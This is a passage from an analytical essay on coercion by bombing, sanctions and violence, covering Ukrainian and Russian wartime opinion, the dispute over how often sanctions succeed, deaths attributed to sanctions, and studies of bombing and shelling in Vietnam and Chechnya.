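Kyzym's result seems to contradict the softening that Getmansky and colleagues saw over two weeks in July 2022. Both findings may be right, because the softening was associated with hearing gunfire and seeing wounded people, which often mean that ground fighting is close. People in the path of that fighting may want it to stop on almost any terms, whereas people who survive a missile launched from hundreds of kilometres away can be mainly angry. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly.

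Effects on the victims themselves can explain only a small part of the national swings. In an early 2026 poll by the Razumkov Centre, a Kyiv research institute, 7.6 per cent of respondents said that attacks had harmed them or their family physically or materially (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026). Even if such harm cut a person's readiness to endure by 20 points, far more than any of these studies found, the national figure would fall by only a point and a half, compared with the 13 points it lost in February.

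The same poll also gives a reason not to conclude that bombing hardly matters. Three-quarters of respondents said that their town or village had suffered from attacks (42.4 per cent seriously, 33.8 per cent slightly), and almost everyone lives with sirens, power cuts and the news. A study that compares struck places with spared ones, as the Strategic Bombing Survey did with German towns, will miss any effect the campaign has on the whole country.

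### What Ukrainians will and won't give up

The clearest long-term change is in what Ukrainians would accept to end the war. In July 2022 political scientists ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between packages of outcomes so that researchers can work out how much each element matters to them. Respondents categorically rejected political and territorial concessions, regardless of how many civilians would die. The researchers repeated the experiment between December 2024 and January 2025 with 2,580 people from largely the same places, adding a version with greater losses from fighting. Respondents still categorically rejected Russian control, but they were less opposed to neutrality or to giving up land.

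Ordinary polls show when attitudes softened. In May 2022 only 8 to 10 per cent of Ukrainians would consider giving up territory, and this changed little until autumn 2023, according to Re: Russia (2024). By May 2024 it was about one in three. Good Authority's *Ukrainians don't think much of Putin's peace plan* reports that opposition to giving up territory stopped falling in late 2024. This timing fits the failed counter-offensive much better than the bombing, which had begun long before and did not stop. Pape would predict roughly this pattern, since a public that expects to win back less territory has less reason to hold out.

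*Where Concessions Meet Resolve* (Alexseev and Dembitskyi, 2025) found that the American summits with Russia, Ukraine and the European Union in August 2025 also significantly raised support for a negotiated settlement and for some territorial concessions.

How much people would give up also depends heavily on what they would get. In the summer of 2026, 60 per cent of Ukrainians rejected withdrawing from Donbas, the eastern region that Russia demands, in return for security guarantees, but the same share would accept freezing the war along the existing front line. bne IntelliNews' *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively* (2026) reported that in March 61 per cent had backed a deal that involved losing territory but included EU membership by 2027, security guarantees and reconstruction.

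As an experiment in its latest poll, KIIS read each respondent one of three versions of a deal that would hand all of Donbas to Russia. The basic version offered unspecified guarantees from America and Europe.

| Version of the deal | Would accept (%) | Categorically against (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine withdraws first, then receives limited American guarantees | 19 | 75 |
| Guarantees, with no details | 33 | 61 |
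| Western troops deploy first, with a duty to repel Russia, then Ukraine withdraws | 42 | 51 |

Between 320 and 355 people heard each version, so each figure could be off by about seven points, but the 23-point gap between the first and last rows is too large to be chance. Changing the promise shifted people's answers more than the endurance figure moved at any time during a year of bombing. This is the clearest sign in the Ukrainian data that assurance matters as much as pain. Russia's missiles can make the war more painful, but they do nothing to persuade Ukrainians that Russia would stop after a withdrawal, and 80 per cent of Ukrainians doubt that the American-backed talks will bring a lasting peace.

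Readiness to endure fell by seven or eight points between the October and December polls, but the share who flatly rejected ceding Donbas was 61 per cent in both. Tired people became less sure how long they could last without becoming more willing to give Russia what it wanted. Coercion theory tends to treat declining endurance and willingness to concede as the same thing.

### Rallying behind the war or behind the government

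In Ukraine, support for resistance and support for the government have often moved separately. OSW attributes part of the public's trust in Zelensky to a rally effect, which was most evident after his public argument with President Trump at the White House in February 2025 and was a response to that argument rather than to bombing. In the summer of 2026, Zelensky's approval fell while readiness to endure the war rose. Among people who distrust him, 65 per cent would still fight on through a winter of blackouts, compared with 89 per cent of those who trust him.

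In Iran, it is much harder to tell whom people were rallying behind. American bombing began on 28 February 2026, weeks after the government had killed thousands of protesters. Many Iranians therefore already had reason to hate the government.

Douhet would have expected such a population to rise, but it did not bring the government down. The government's survival doesn't show whether the attack united the country, as people who believe in a rally effect could argue, because fear explains the quiet equally well. Someone who had just watched security forces shoot demonstrators would have good reason to stay at home whatever they thought of the Americans. People under bombardment are also busy finding food and shelter, as the informant in Hanover said of the Germans.

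Events before the war cast some doubt on whether a rally would last. Israel bombed Iran for twelve days in June 2025, with American aircraft joining near the end, and commentators said then too that Iranians were uniting. About six months later, anti-government protesters filled the streets. Any unity the June attack produced was too weak or too brief to prevent those protests.

Polls don't settle the matter, because the two main ways of polling Iranians have tended to give very different results. Telephone surveys, such as those by the Canadian firm IranPoll, have usually found a good deal of support for the political system. Anonymous online surveys by GAMAAN, a research group based in the Netherlands, have found large majorities against it. People in Iran have reason to give a caller a safe answer. Online respondents have more protection, but GAMAAN recruits partly through social media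 and tools for getting round censorship, which opponents of the government are more likely to use.

Rickard and colleagues describe how this distorts wartime polling. People who favour one side but live under its enemy's control may decline to take part, so a survey will undercount them even if everyone who answers is honest. In Iran after the killings of protesters, such refusals would leave too few opponents of the government in a telephone sample. A rise in declared support during the bombing could then reflect anger at the attackers, refusals by frightened opponents, or both. Researchers could tell these apart by questioning the same people before and after the attack and recording who refused, as Rickard and colleagues did in Ukraine.

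### Russians under Ukrainian drones

Ukraine has also been bombing Russia, mostly with drones, and has made oil refineries a main target. These strikes are closer to denial than Russia's attacks on Ukrainian heating, because refineries supply the army and help fund the war. They also affect motorists and households. Being bombed has evidently not made most Ukrainians want fewer strikes on Russia. In KIIS's late October poll, 80 per cent wanted the refinery strikes to continue even if the United States cut its help in response, and 11 per cent wanted them to stop. Over a third of those in the Razumkov poll wanted more attacks on critical infrastructure in Russia.

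The strikes' effect on Russian opinion is harder to establish. Russian censorship laws threaten opponents of the war with long prison sentences, and Rickard and colleagues note that the deaths have fallen most heavily on the country's outlying regions. Research they cite found that Russians' support for their government depends partly on how popular they think it is. A poll showing strong support may therefore help create some of that support, and many Russians could privately change their minds before polls showed it.

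The Levada Centre, Russia's best-known independent pollster, found throughout 2025 that large majorities backed the army's actions and that a smaller majority preferred peace talks to continued fighting. Support for talks was higher than two years earlier. Drone strikes, sanctions and rising prices may each have contributed. But Washington also opened direct negotiations with Moscow in 2025, and people find it easier to support talks their government is already holding.

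Russians have less to fear from a compromise than Ukrainians do, because no settlement under discussion would put them under foreign rule. In Pape's terms, they gain less by fighting on, so the same hardship should in principle weigh more heavily against continuing the war. But they have far fewer ways to turn a wish for peace into policy. A Ukrainian government that ceded Donbas would have to face voters after the war, and Zelensky has said that any compromise would need a referendum. The Russian government can continue the war even though most Russians would rather end it through negotiations.

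## What sanctions show about pressure on populations and on named people

Economic sanctions, which restrict trade or finance to change another government's political behaviour, also rely on private hardship to influence official decisions. Governments have tried this far more often with sanctions than with bombs. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson was confident that it worked, saying that a boycotted nation was "in sight of surrender". Scholars have since reached very different counts of how often sanctions succeed.

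### Forty successes or five

Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott (1990) judged that 40 of 115 uses of sanctions since 1914 had succeeded, about a third. Pape (1997) reviewed those 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* and accepted five as successes.

| What Pape thought had happened | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force, or the threat of it, settled the matter | 18 | India's army conquered Hyderabad in four days in 1948 |
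| The target made no real concession | 8 | Taiwan went on reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop |
| The quarrel was about trade or compensation | 6 | The United States argued with Chile over the price of copper |
| The evidence could not settle it | 3 | The Dutch gave up Indonesia while losing a war there and risking American aid |
| Sanctions worked | 5 | South Korea cancelled a nuclear reprocessing plant |

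The two sides mostly agree on the events but disagree about what counts as a success. Hufbauer and his co-authors give each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the scores and count 9 or more as a success, so a goal partly achieved (3) with some real help from sanctions (3) is enough. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) describes that degree of help as "substantial" in one chapter and "modest" in another. Pape credits sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand and nothing else explains the concession better.

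Uganda shows how a single mark can decide whether a case counts as a success. Britain cut most of its aid to Idi Amin's government in 1972, and the United States banned all trade with it in October 1978. Within weeks Amin attacked Tanzania, Tanzania invaded in return, and by the spring he had fled. Hufbauer and colleagues use his fall as an example of complete success for the sanctioning side, which earns a 4. They multiply that by a mark for how much the sanctions contributed. A minor contribution (2) would give a score of 8, which counts as a failure, while a slightly larger one (3) would give 12, which counts as a success.

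The 1990 study counted the American sanctions on Uganda as a success, on the grounds that they had eroded Amin's remaining support and so helped the Tanzanians. Pape replies that Amin lost his supporters by murdering them, and that he was short of money because Uganda's coffee output had fallen by 45 per cent in four years. Pape has the better argument on Uganda, since the American ban had hardly begun when the fighting started.

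Pape is less convincing on Suez. Britain and France landed troops in Egypt on 5 November 1956. The next day the United States refused Britain dollar credits to buy oil, and Britain and France agreed to a ceasefire. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* lists Suez among America's successes, as the 1990 study did. Pape attributes the ceasefire to a Soviet ultimatum that hinted at rocket attacks. His main evidence is a telegram to President Eisenhower in which the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, said he feared a major war but did not mention money. Pape also found that Britain lost $85 million of its reserves that week, not the $280 million that the chancellor, Harold Macmillan, later claimed to have reported.

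But Eden was writing to the man withholding the credits, and had good reason not to admit that the pressure had worked. Exchange-rate data in *Suez and Sterling, 1956* indicate that markets had doubted the pound since July. So Washington did not create the crisis, but it could refuse to end it, and Pape accepts that it blocked Britain's access to the International Monetary Fund later that month to speed up the troops' withdrawal. His own rule treats a case as indeterminate when economic and military threats arrive days apart and no reliable statement from the decision-makers separates their effects, and Suez seems to fit that description.

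Reclassifying one case would not restore the 40 claimed successes. Pape removes 30 of the 115 cases as wartime blockades, trade disputes or duplicates, and even if all three of his doubtful cases were successes, the rate would be 8 in 85, or 9 per cent. However, he re-examined only the claimed successes and did not check the failures for partial successes that had been marked too harshly, so his corrections could only reduce the number of successes.

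Elliott replied in 1998 that the study had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. On those terms, both figures can be right, since sanctions helped in roughly a third of cases and achieved the outcome alone in perhaps one in twenty or one in ten. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) records that optimists and sceptics had both cited the same 34 per cent figure.

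Later counts have tried to reduce the selection problem, which also affects the bombing studies, by including threats. The 2007 edition covers 174 episodes, including some that ended at the threat, and splits them into 204 observations, of which 70, again 34 per cent, were successes. TIES, a larger dataset by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and colleagues, covers about 1,400 threatened or imposed sanctions from 1945 to 2005. Many of them are trade disputes, which Pape would exclude, and the success rate depends heavily on whether a negotiated settlement counts. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has argued from American trade, labour and environmental disputes that a large share of successes come before sanctions are imposed. He is probably right, but a government that will change a fishing rule to avoid a tariff may still refuse to give up territory.

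### Hardship and the people who decide

The five cases Pape accepts provide little evidence that suffering produces concessions. The losses in the table are the 1990 study's estimates.

| Year | Who sanctioned whom | What the target did | Loss to the target (% of national income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Britain, the Soviet Union | Released six British prisoners | Negligible |
| 1975 | United States and Canada, South Korea | Cancelled the reprocessing plant | Nil |
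| 1979 | Arab League, Canada | Kept its embassy in Tel Aviv | Negligible |
| 1987 | United States, El Salvador | Kept three murderers in prison | Nil |
| 1989 | India, Nepal | Agreed not to buy Chinese weapons | 4.6 |

Four of the five governments gave way although their people had lost almost nothing; they were dealing with minor matters, or with a partner they wanted to keep. Only in Nepal might hardship have led people to force their government to give in, as Douhet predicted. India partly closed the border, and thirteen months later the king handed power to a government that agreed to consult India on defence. But Pape could not establish whether the sanctions had influenced the opposition leaders who called the decisive strikes.

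Hufbauer and colleagues do find that sanctions work better when they cause more economic damage. In their 2007 data, target countries lost an average of 3.3 per cent of national income in successful cases and 1.6 per cent in failures. But they exclude Iraq, the country that suffered most, as an extreme outlier. By Pape's figures, Iraq lost 48 per cent of its national income for over five years without giving way. In his recoded data, the only arguable successes among the eight hardest-hit countries are the two that lost least, Nepal and Lesotho.

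A government can also shift most of the hardship from sanctions onto people who have no means of changing its policy. Britain and the United Nations tried to cut off Rhodesia's trade after its white minority declared independence in 1965. The economy shrank by 5 per cent in a year and then grew by almost 8 per cent a year until 1974. Black incomes fell while white living standards rose, and black Rhodesians had almost no say in who governed. Saddam Hussein similarly kept his most loyal supporters comfortable at the expense of other Iraqis.

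Hufbauer and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. Sanctions succeeded in 47 per cent of attempts against democracies and 28 per cent against autocracies, although the difference shrinks after allowing for other factors. Sanctions also succeeded in 46 per cent of cases between friendly countries and 19 per cent between antagonists. Seven of the nine successes against antagonists involved military force or the threat of it.

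Assurance can help win concessions when pain is not enough. Pape predicted in 1997 that Libya might surrender the men suspected of bombing a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, because the issue did not threaten Muammar Gaddafi's hold on power. Libya handed over two suspects in 1999, after Britain and the United States had agreed to a trial in the Netherlands, and the United Nations immediately suspended its sanctions.

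### What sanctions do to public opinion

Most of this record concerns governments. Only a few researchers have asked people under sanctions what they think, and the best-known experiments come from Russia. Timothy Frye, a political scientist at Columbia University, describes his experiment in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally Around the Flag*. In November 2016, more than two years after Russia's annexation of Crimea led to Western sanctions, he surveyed 2,000 Russians and randomly varied the wording of the questions. Some people read about the sanctions, and some also read about the annexation, before everyone rated the country's leaders.

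Mentioning the sanctions had little effect on support for the leadership. People reminded of Crimea gave an average rating of 3.71, compared with 3.59 for those reminded only of American sanctions, a small difference that is unlikely to be chance. Frye's published article, *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, adds another survey and reports that information about sanctions did not rally support for the government. Some groups withdrew their support, and opinions of the country imposing the sanctions got worse.

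So the cause of the dispute affected Russians' views more than the sanctions did. But the questionnaire only reminded people of sanctions that most of them already knew about, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would react to losing a job.

In Israel, mild sanctions did provoke a rally. *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries*, by Grossman, Manekin and Margalit, studied the European Union's 2015 decision to label goods made in settlements in the occupied West Bank. The decision increased support for hardline policies and made Israelis more suspicious of Europe. The labels cost most Israelis nothing, so they were reacting to the insult. A survey experiment then varied the kind of sanctions and who imposed them. Support for concessions rose only in the most extreme version, comprehensive sanctions by a close ally.

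Sanctions can also weaken support for the government's opponents inside the country. In the doctoral dissertation *Three Essays on the Initiation*, Liou found that telling people about sanctions on their country made them less sympathetic to anti-government protesters, in large part because they saw the sanctioning country as a threat.

Russia since 2022 is a harder test because the sanctions are much heavier. Yet a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Levada Centre, reported in *Western Sanctions Have Largely Spared Ordinary Russians* (El Baz, Smeltz and colleagues), found that at first they had little effect on most people's daily lives and that support for the war continued. But *Few Russians Are Anxious about Western Sanctions* (Sullivan, Smeltz and colleagues) reports that the minority who felt economic strain were more likely to want peace negotiations.

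That minority has grown. *Russian Attitudes Are Shifting as the War's Effects Come Home*, a 2026 analysis by Maria Snegovaya and Jade McGlynn for CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that the share of Russians whose finances had got worse rose from 20 to 41 per cent between January 2024 and March 2026. Putin's approval fell from 87 per cent in August 2025 to 79 per cent the following April. Snegovaya and McGlynn divide his supporters into "hawks", about 15 per cent of the public, and "loyalists", 35 to 40 per cent, who mainly want to be left alone. Hawks tend to rally when Russia comes under attack, while loyalists drift away when they personally suffer from the war. In the border regions, people who had personally suffered shortages or restrictions were about 1.5 times as likely to favour withdrawal and negotiations.

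Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Snegovaya and McGlynn include the first sanctions of 2022 among the shocks that reduced Putin's approval, but Levada recorded a rise from about 70 per cent that February to more than 80 per cent in March. The invasion and the sanctions came within days of each other, so polls cannot separate their effects. Better-off Russians support the war more, but supporters of the war may also view their finances more favourably. Ukrainian strikes on refineries and the cost of the war have hurt the economy too. Only about 18 per cent of Russians would return the occupied land, so Russians, like Ukrainians, can be tired of the war without accepting the other side's terms.

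Sanctions seem most likely to raise support for a government when they cost people little and touch a cause those people already believe in, and most likely to lower it when people with little interest in politics lose money. Neither effect has been large enough to change a government's policy in the countries studied. Snegovaya and McGlynn doubt that public opinion alone will make the Kremlin stop.

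### Deaths

Heavy sanctions can also kill. In *Effects of International Sanctions on Age-Specific Mortality* (*The Lancet Global Health*), Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) estimated that sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the United Nations caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, with a plausible range of 368,000 to 761,000. They put battle deaths at about 106,000 a year.

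One study compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, allowing for income, schooling, war and other differences. It also gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones. Under sanctions, death rates rose by nearly 9 per cent among children under five and by about 2.4 per cent among people aged 60 to 80. Death rates had not been rising in the years before sanctions began, which is evidence that sanctions do not simply follow disasters.

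The effect also grew with time, with infant mortality about 6 per cent higher in the first three years of economic sanctions and more than 10 per cent higher after seven. Pape calculated that where sanctions worked, or might have, they took 14 months on average. If he is right, many of the deaths happen after the best chance of success has passed. Over the whole period, 77 per cent of the deaths were among people under 15 or between 60 and 80, who are among the least able to put pressure on a government.

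The total is much less certain than the range suggests. Rodríguez and colleagues also used a kind of natural experiment based on how differently each country votes from the United States and Europe at the United Nations, since Western governments rarely sanction countries that vote as they do. For sanctions imposed without the United Nations, this test confirmed an increase in deaths only among babies under a year old. It also assumes that a country's foreign policy is connected with its death rate only through sanctions, but governments hostile to the West may also run worse hospitals. Rodríguez and colleagues did find that the main result mostly held when they controlled for economic policy.

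The worldwide figure also depends on which countries count as sanctioned. The estimated deaths make up 3.6 per cent of all deaths in sanctioned countries, which implies that nearly 16 million people a year die there from all causes, over a quarter of the world total. The list must therefore include very populous countries, probably China, which has been under Western arms embargoes since 1989. The main calculation treats a country as either sanctioned or not, so it applies an average effect even where the sanctions may have been narrow. A small error in that effect would add or remove a great many deaths.

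Rodríguez and colleagues found no detectable effect from United Nations sanctions, but caution that their data cannot rule out a serious one. Rodríguez has been an expert witness in litigation over Venezuela, and his co-author Weisbrot is a director of the research centre that funded the study. The data are public, so others can check them.

Iraq is a reason for caution about any such estimate. Pape's article repeated an estimate that sanctions had killed as many as 567,000 Iraqi children. Later surveys found no such rise in child deaths, and researchers writing in *BMJ Global Health* in 2017 concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated a survey that appeared to confirm the rise.

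### Sanctions on named people

The outcry over Iraq helped to persuade governments to aim sanctions at those responsible. They froze the assets of ministers, generals and financiers, barred them from travelling, and used arms embargoes in place of general trade bans. In a discussion headed "The Incredible Lightness of 'Smart Sanctions'", Hufbauer and colleagues were unimpressed by these measures.

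The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers, assessed about 60 episodes of targeted UN sanctions since the early 1990s. It judged them effective about 10 per cent of the time at coercing a target into changing its behaviour, 28 per cent at constraining what the target could do, and 27 per cent at signalling disapproval. The coercion figure represents only about six episodes. Most episodes also involved diplomacy, peacekeepers or force, and many of the measures were arms embargoes that named nobody. Still, the gap between coercing and constraining resembles the one Pape found between punishment and denial. Freezing a warlord's money, for example, may stop him buying weapons even if it doesn't persuade him to change his aims.

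The largest trial of pressure on named individuals followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Western governments froze the property of dozens of very rich Russian businessmen, seized their yachts and barred them from London and the Riviera. Some politicians hoped that these men would persuade Putin to stop, or that the elite would turn on him. Officials tailored the measures to each man after studying his companies, houses and connections.

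A few of the men did speak out. Oleg Tinkov, who founded an online bank, denounced the war in April 2022 and soon sold his stake for what he said was 3 per cent of its true value. Arkady Volozh, a founder of the technology company Yandex, called the invasion barbaric in 2023. Britain lifted its sanctions on Tinkov that year, and the European Union lifted its own on Volozh in 2024. The pressure worked on both men, but they were living abroad, and breaking with the Kremlin left them unable to influence the war.

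Businessmen who still had something to lose in Russia mostly kept quiet or made vague appeals for peace. Mikhail Fridman, a banker who had lived in London, said that anyone who expected him to talk Putin out of the war did not understand how Russia worked. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but events have supported him. Putin had launched the invasion without consulting big business, and the businessmen depended on him for their licences, contracts and safety. Western sanctions increased that dependence by making it harder to keep a fortune outside Russia. Fridman returned to Moscow in 2023.

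The Russian state also protected some of the sanctions' targets. Economists Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema found that companies sanctioned after the annexation of Crimea suffered compared with similar ones, but that the government shielded those it considered strategic. After 2022, departing Western firms sold their Russian businesses cheaply, often to well-connected people. By 2025 *Forbes* counted more than 140 Russian billionaires, a record, compared with fewer than 90 in 2022.

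The sanctions still had some use, because a frozen account can't pay for smuggled electronics. But as a way to coerce individuals, they had the wrong targets and gave them little assurance that complying would bring relief. Few people on the lists knew exactly what would get them off, and an official who lifted sanctions on a rich Russian risked a scandal.

Western governments also sanctioned relatives, including Putin's two adult daughters, partly because rich men move property into their families' names. In 2023 the European Union's General Court limited this practice by annulling the sanctions on Violetta Prigozhina, whose son Yevgeny Prigozhin ran the Wagner mercenary company. The court ruled that being his mother was not enough to justify them.

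## Whether threats work better when they single people out

The European Union put Violetta Prigozhina on its sanctions list because she was Yevgeny Prigozhin's mother, so she could not get off it by behaving differently. Kalyvas's *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, a study of why armies and rebels kill civilians, argues that this kind of pressure usually fails, because a threat controls what people do only if obeying it keeps them safe. Kalyvas calls violence selective when the attacker tries to establish what each victim has done, and indiscriminate when belonging to a family, a village or a nation is enough to make someone a target.

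Suppose two villagers are each deciding whether to carry food to rebels. In one village, the army has informers and arrests people who help the rebels, though it occasionally arrests the wrong person. In the other, the army shells the whole village whenever rebels have been nearby, and the rebels warn their helpers and share their shelters with them. The table gives invented figures for each villager's chance of dying within a year, in per cent.

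| | Stays out of it | Helps the rebels |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests based on informers | 2 | 20 |
| Shelling of the whole village | 10 | 8 |
| Shelling twice as heavy | 20 | 16 |

A villager threatened with arrest stays safe by obeying, but a villager under shelling is slightly safer helping the rebels. Doubling the shelling raises that advantage from two points to four.

Kalyvas quotes a German report from the occupied Soviet Union in which the average citizen reasons roughly that one side or the other will shoot him if he stays with the Germans, but that he has a good chance of surviving if he joins the partisans. In occupied Poland, resistance members often had better identity papers than other people and an organisation that would hide them. Neutral Poles often assumed that the police would release them once their innocence was clear, and many died because of this assumption.

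The argument applies only where people have a rival to turn to. Kalyvas accepts that random terror may work for a dictator who has no armed opponent. Greek psychiatrists who studied Athens under German occupation found most people paralysed by the daily expectation of unpredictable misfortune. Such paralysis suits an occupier who only wants people to stay at home, but it doesn't produce informers or recruits.

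Control of the ground also matters. In the Greek civil war, villagers in rebel areas were surly for the first few days after government troops arrived in 1949, but began giving them information once they realised the soldiers meant to stay. Many South Vietnamese peasants whom the army had forced into camps sympathised with the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, but the camps never became a security problem. In both places the army could punish and protect people day after day.

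A personal threat isn't necessarily selective. If a stranger names a woman's children in a message but will carry on whatever she does, complying protects her no more than it protects a villager under indiscriminate shelling. Selective violence can also be widespread. By one estimate, the Viet Cong assassinated as many as 50,000 individually chosen people in 15 years. Armies often use indiscriminate violence anyway because, as *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* argues, it takes far fewer resources than finding out who did what.

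### Bombed hamlets in South Vietnam

Kalyvas conjectured that indiscriminate violence backfires, and later helped to test the claim. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas used American military records on more than 10,000 hamlets in the second half of 1969. Officers had rated each hamlet on a five-point scale from full government control to full Viet Cong control, and pilots had logged where they dropped their bombs.

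American aircraft mostly bombed places the Viet Cong already held, so simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets would not show what the bombing did. Kocher and colleagues took hamlets with the same control rating in July and compared the December ratings of those bombed in September with the ratings of those that were not. The table, calculated from their counts, shows the percentage of hamlets whose rating had moved in each direction. It leaves out hamlets under full government control, only ten of which were bombed.

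| Control in July | Towards the government: not bombed | Towards the government: bombed | Towards the Viet Cong: not bombed | Towards the Viet Cong: bombed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate government | 12 | 1 | 25 | 36 |
| Contested | 29 | 23 | 17 | 21 |
| Moderate Viet Cong | 50 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Full Viet Cong | 49 | 26 | no further to go | no further to go |

The government did worse in bombed hamlets in every row, although the gap among contested hamlets could be chance. It was gaining ground across the country at the time, so bombing mostly slowed its gains.

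The pilots may still have been bombing places where the Viet Cong were about to do well anyway, so Kocher and colleagues matched each bombed hamlet with similar unbombed ones. In this comparison, a contested hamlet was about eight percentage points more likely to end up under moderate Viet Cong control if it had been bombed. They also used ratings from July and August to predict the September bombing, then tested whether the predicted bombing changed control in December. One version of this second method gives an impossible result, in which being bombed moves a hamlet more than nine points on a scale where the largest possible move is four. The likely reason is that Viet Cong strength in July affected control in December in ways unrelated to the bombing.

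Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, raise the same objection and have a better answer to it. From 1970, American planners used a security grade for each hamlet, which a mainframe computer calculated from the answers to 169 questions. The computer rounded its partial scores, so 4.4999 became a 4 and 4.5001 became a 5. Two hamlets with almost identical answers could receive different grades, and planners bombed hamlets with lower grades more. In the following quarter, the share of months with strikes was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a cut-off than for those just above it, compared with an average of 28 per cent.

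For places near a cut-off, which side they fell on was close to random. Nobody in the field could have manipulated the scores, and the two groups had looked alike beforehand. In 1969, when the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to the planners, falling below a cut-off made no difference to the bombing.

Dell and Querubin estimate that going from no strikes to the average number made a village 27 percentage points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad. Overall, 38 per cent of villages had one. Viet Cong attacks on officials, local forces or civilians became 9 points more likely. The local government became 25 points less likely to collect taxes, and children's access to primary school fell by 16 points.

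Those figures are extrapolated from a small difference in bombing. The rounding changed the amount of bombing over the rest of the war by only about a sixth of the average, so the gap in guerrilla squads that Dell and Querubin actually observed must have been roughly four or five points. The figures also come from places that planners bombed because of a marginal grade, without good intelligence, and a strike on a known headquarters might have had a different effect. But two studies that used different methods and covered different periods found effects in the same direction, which is strong evidence that bombing villages helped the Viet Cong.

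Neither study compares bombing with selective violence, so they support only half of Kalyvas's argument. The closest comparison is across the boundary between two military regions. The US Army ran one and relied on firepower, while the Marines ran the other and put small units into villages to work with local security forces. Dell and Querubin found fewer Viet Cong attacks and better opinions of the Americans on the Marines' side. But the Marines also built schools and provided medical care, so the difference can't be attributed to more careful use of force.

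In one leaflet, the Americans showed Vietnamese villagers a picture of a flattened village and warned that theirs would look like this if they supported the Viet Cong. In another, they told villagers to protect their lives by asking the Viet Cong to leave. But unarmed farmers couldn't evict armed men, and no family could make itself safe by obeying alone. The leaflets also drifted for kilometres, so people couldn't tell whether the warning was meant for them.

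### Random shelling in Chechnya

The best-known contrary result comes from Lyall (2009), *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, which studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on villages and towns in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. One Russian base fired at random times by doctrine, to keep insurgents uneasy. At the other, soldiers mostly fired by accident or because they were drunk. The shells therefore fell almost at random, and Lyall paired each shelled place with a similar one that had not been shelled.

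Insurgent attacks in the shelled places fell from an average of 2.11 in the 90 days before a strike to 1.50 in the 90 days after. In the comparison places they fell from 2.15 to 2.05. Lyall attributes the difference, about half an attack per strike or 24 per cent, to the shelling. Attacks did not rise in neighbouring villages, as they would have if the fighters had moved there.

Kalyvas's argument does not easily explain this, because obedience could not protect villagers from a drunken gunner. Lyall suggests that villagers pressed the insurgents, who could not protect them, to stop drawing fire. Chechen fighters were organised village by village and depended on local goodwill. Kocher and colleagues point out that villagers had less influence over the Viet Cong, because it had a national hierarchy and help from North Vietnam.

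Kocher and colleagues also object to measuring insurgent strength by counting attacks. Insurgents who fully control a village have no need to attack anyone there, so a quiet village may be one they have lost or one they have won. The objection is fair in general, but random shelling seems unlikely to have given the insurgents control of Chechen villages, since their numbers fell from at least 10,000 to a few hundred during the war.

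*Random or Retributive?* (2016) offers the more damaging reply, using ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages to argue that revenge came late. After random shelling, insurgent activity rose in the same area, but only after six months or more. After deliberate reprisals, it rose elsewhere after at least nine months, because the avengers wanted to spare their own villages another reprisal. A 90-day window would miss both increases.

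Lyall had considered such a delay and found that the risk of a first attack was highest in the two weeks after a strike and then declined. But the model used for that check can describe only a risk that steadily rises or steadily falls, so it could not have detected a quiet half-year followed by a surge. Village accounts can explain why people waited, but not how often they did. Both findings could be true if shelling suppressed attacks for a season and caused others later. Lyall warns against drawing conclusions about the outcome of a war from 90 days.

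Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, thinks the amount of violence explains why such results conflict. Suppose that for every four shots fired, rebels hit three government supporters, while the army, which knows less, hits only one rebel supporter. The army then has to fire three times as many shots to hit as many opposing supporters. If it can fire far more than that, helping the rebels becomes more dangerous than helping the government, even though the government has killed far more innocent people.

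In Zhukov's data for 14 Chechen districts, rebel attacks rose with government operations up to a high level and then collapsed. One version of the model puts the turning point at 187 operations a month, but the average district had 17, so hardly any cases lie near it. The same model predicts 297 rebel attacks just before the turn, although no district recorded more than 64 in a month. The rise is much better supported than the fall, and it means that a government that stops short of extreme brutality, as most do, can expect indiscriminate violence to lead to more rebel attacks.

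Better information should lower the amount of violence a government needs. In the countries Zhukov studied, governments with more secret police agencies seemed to reach the turning point at about half the level of violence, though these governments differ from others in many ways. Lyall tested the idea more directly in a 2010 article that compared Russian sweeps of Chechen villages with sweeps in which pro-Russian Chechens took part. Insurgent attacks were about 40 per cent lower after the sweeps with Chechens, who could more easily tell which families had sons fighting with the insurgents.

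### Threats carried out on relatives

Those families were often the real target, because the security forces could reach the fighters' parents but not the fighters. openDemocracy's *Chechnya the torchings* reports that Human Rights Watch knew of 25 houses that Chechen security forces had burned as punishment between June 2008 and March 2009, as part of a wider persecution of alleged rebels' relatives. The count doesn't show how many sons came home, and suicide bombers struck Chechnya again in the summer of 2009.

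Schelling distinguished threats that try to stop someone from acting, which is deterrence, from threats that try to make someone act, which he called compellence, a word he coined. A threat meant to keep a soldier from deserting is deterrence, while one meant to make him desert would be compellence.

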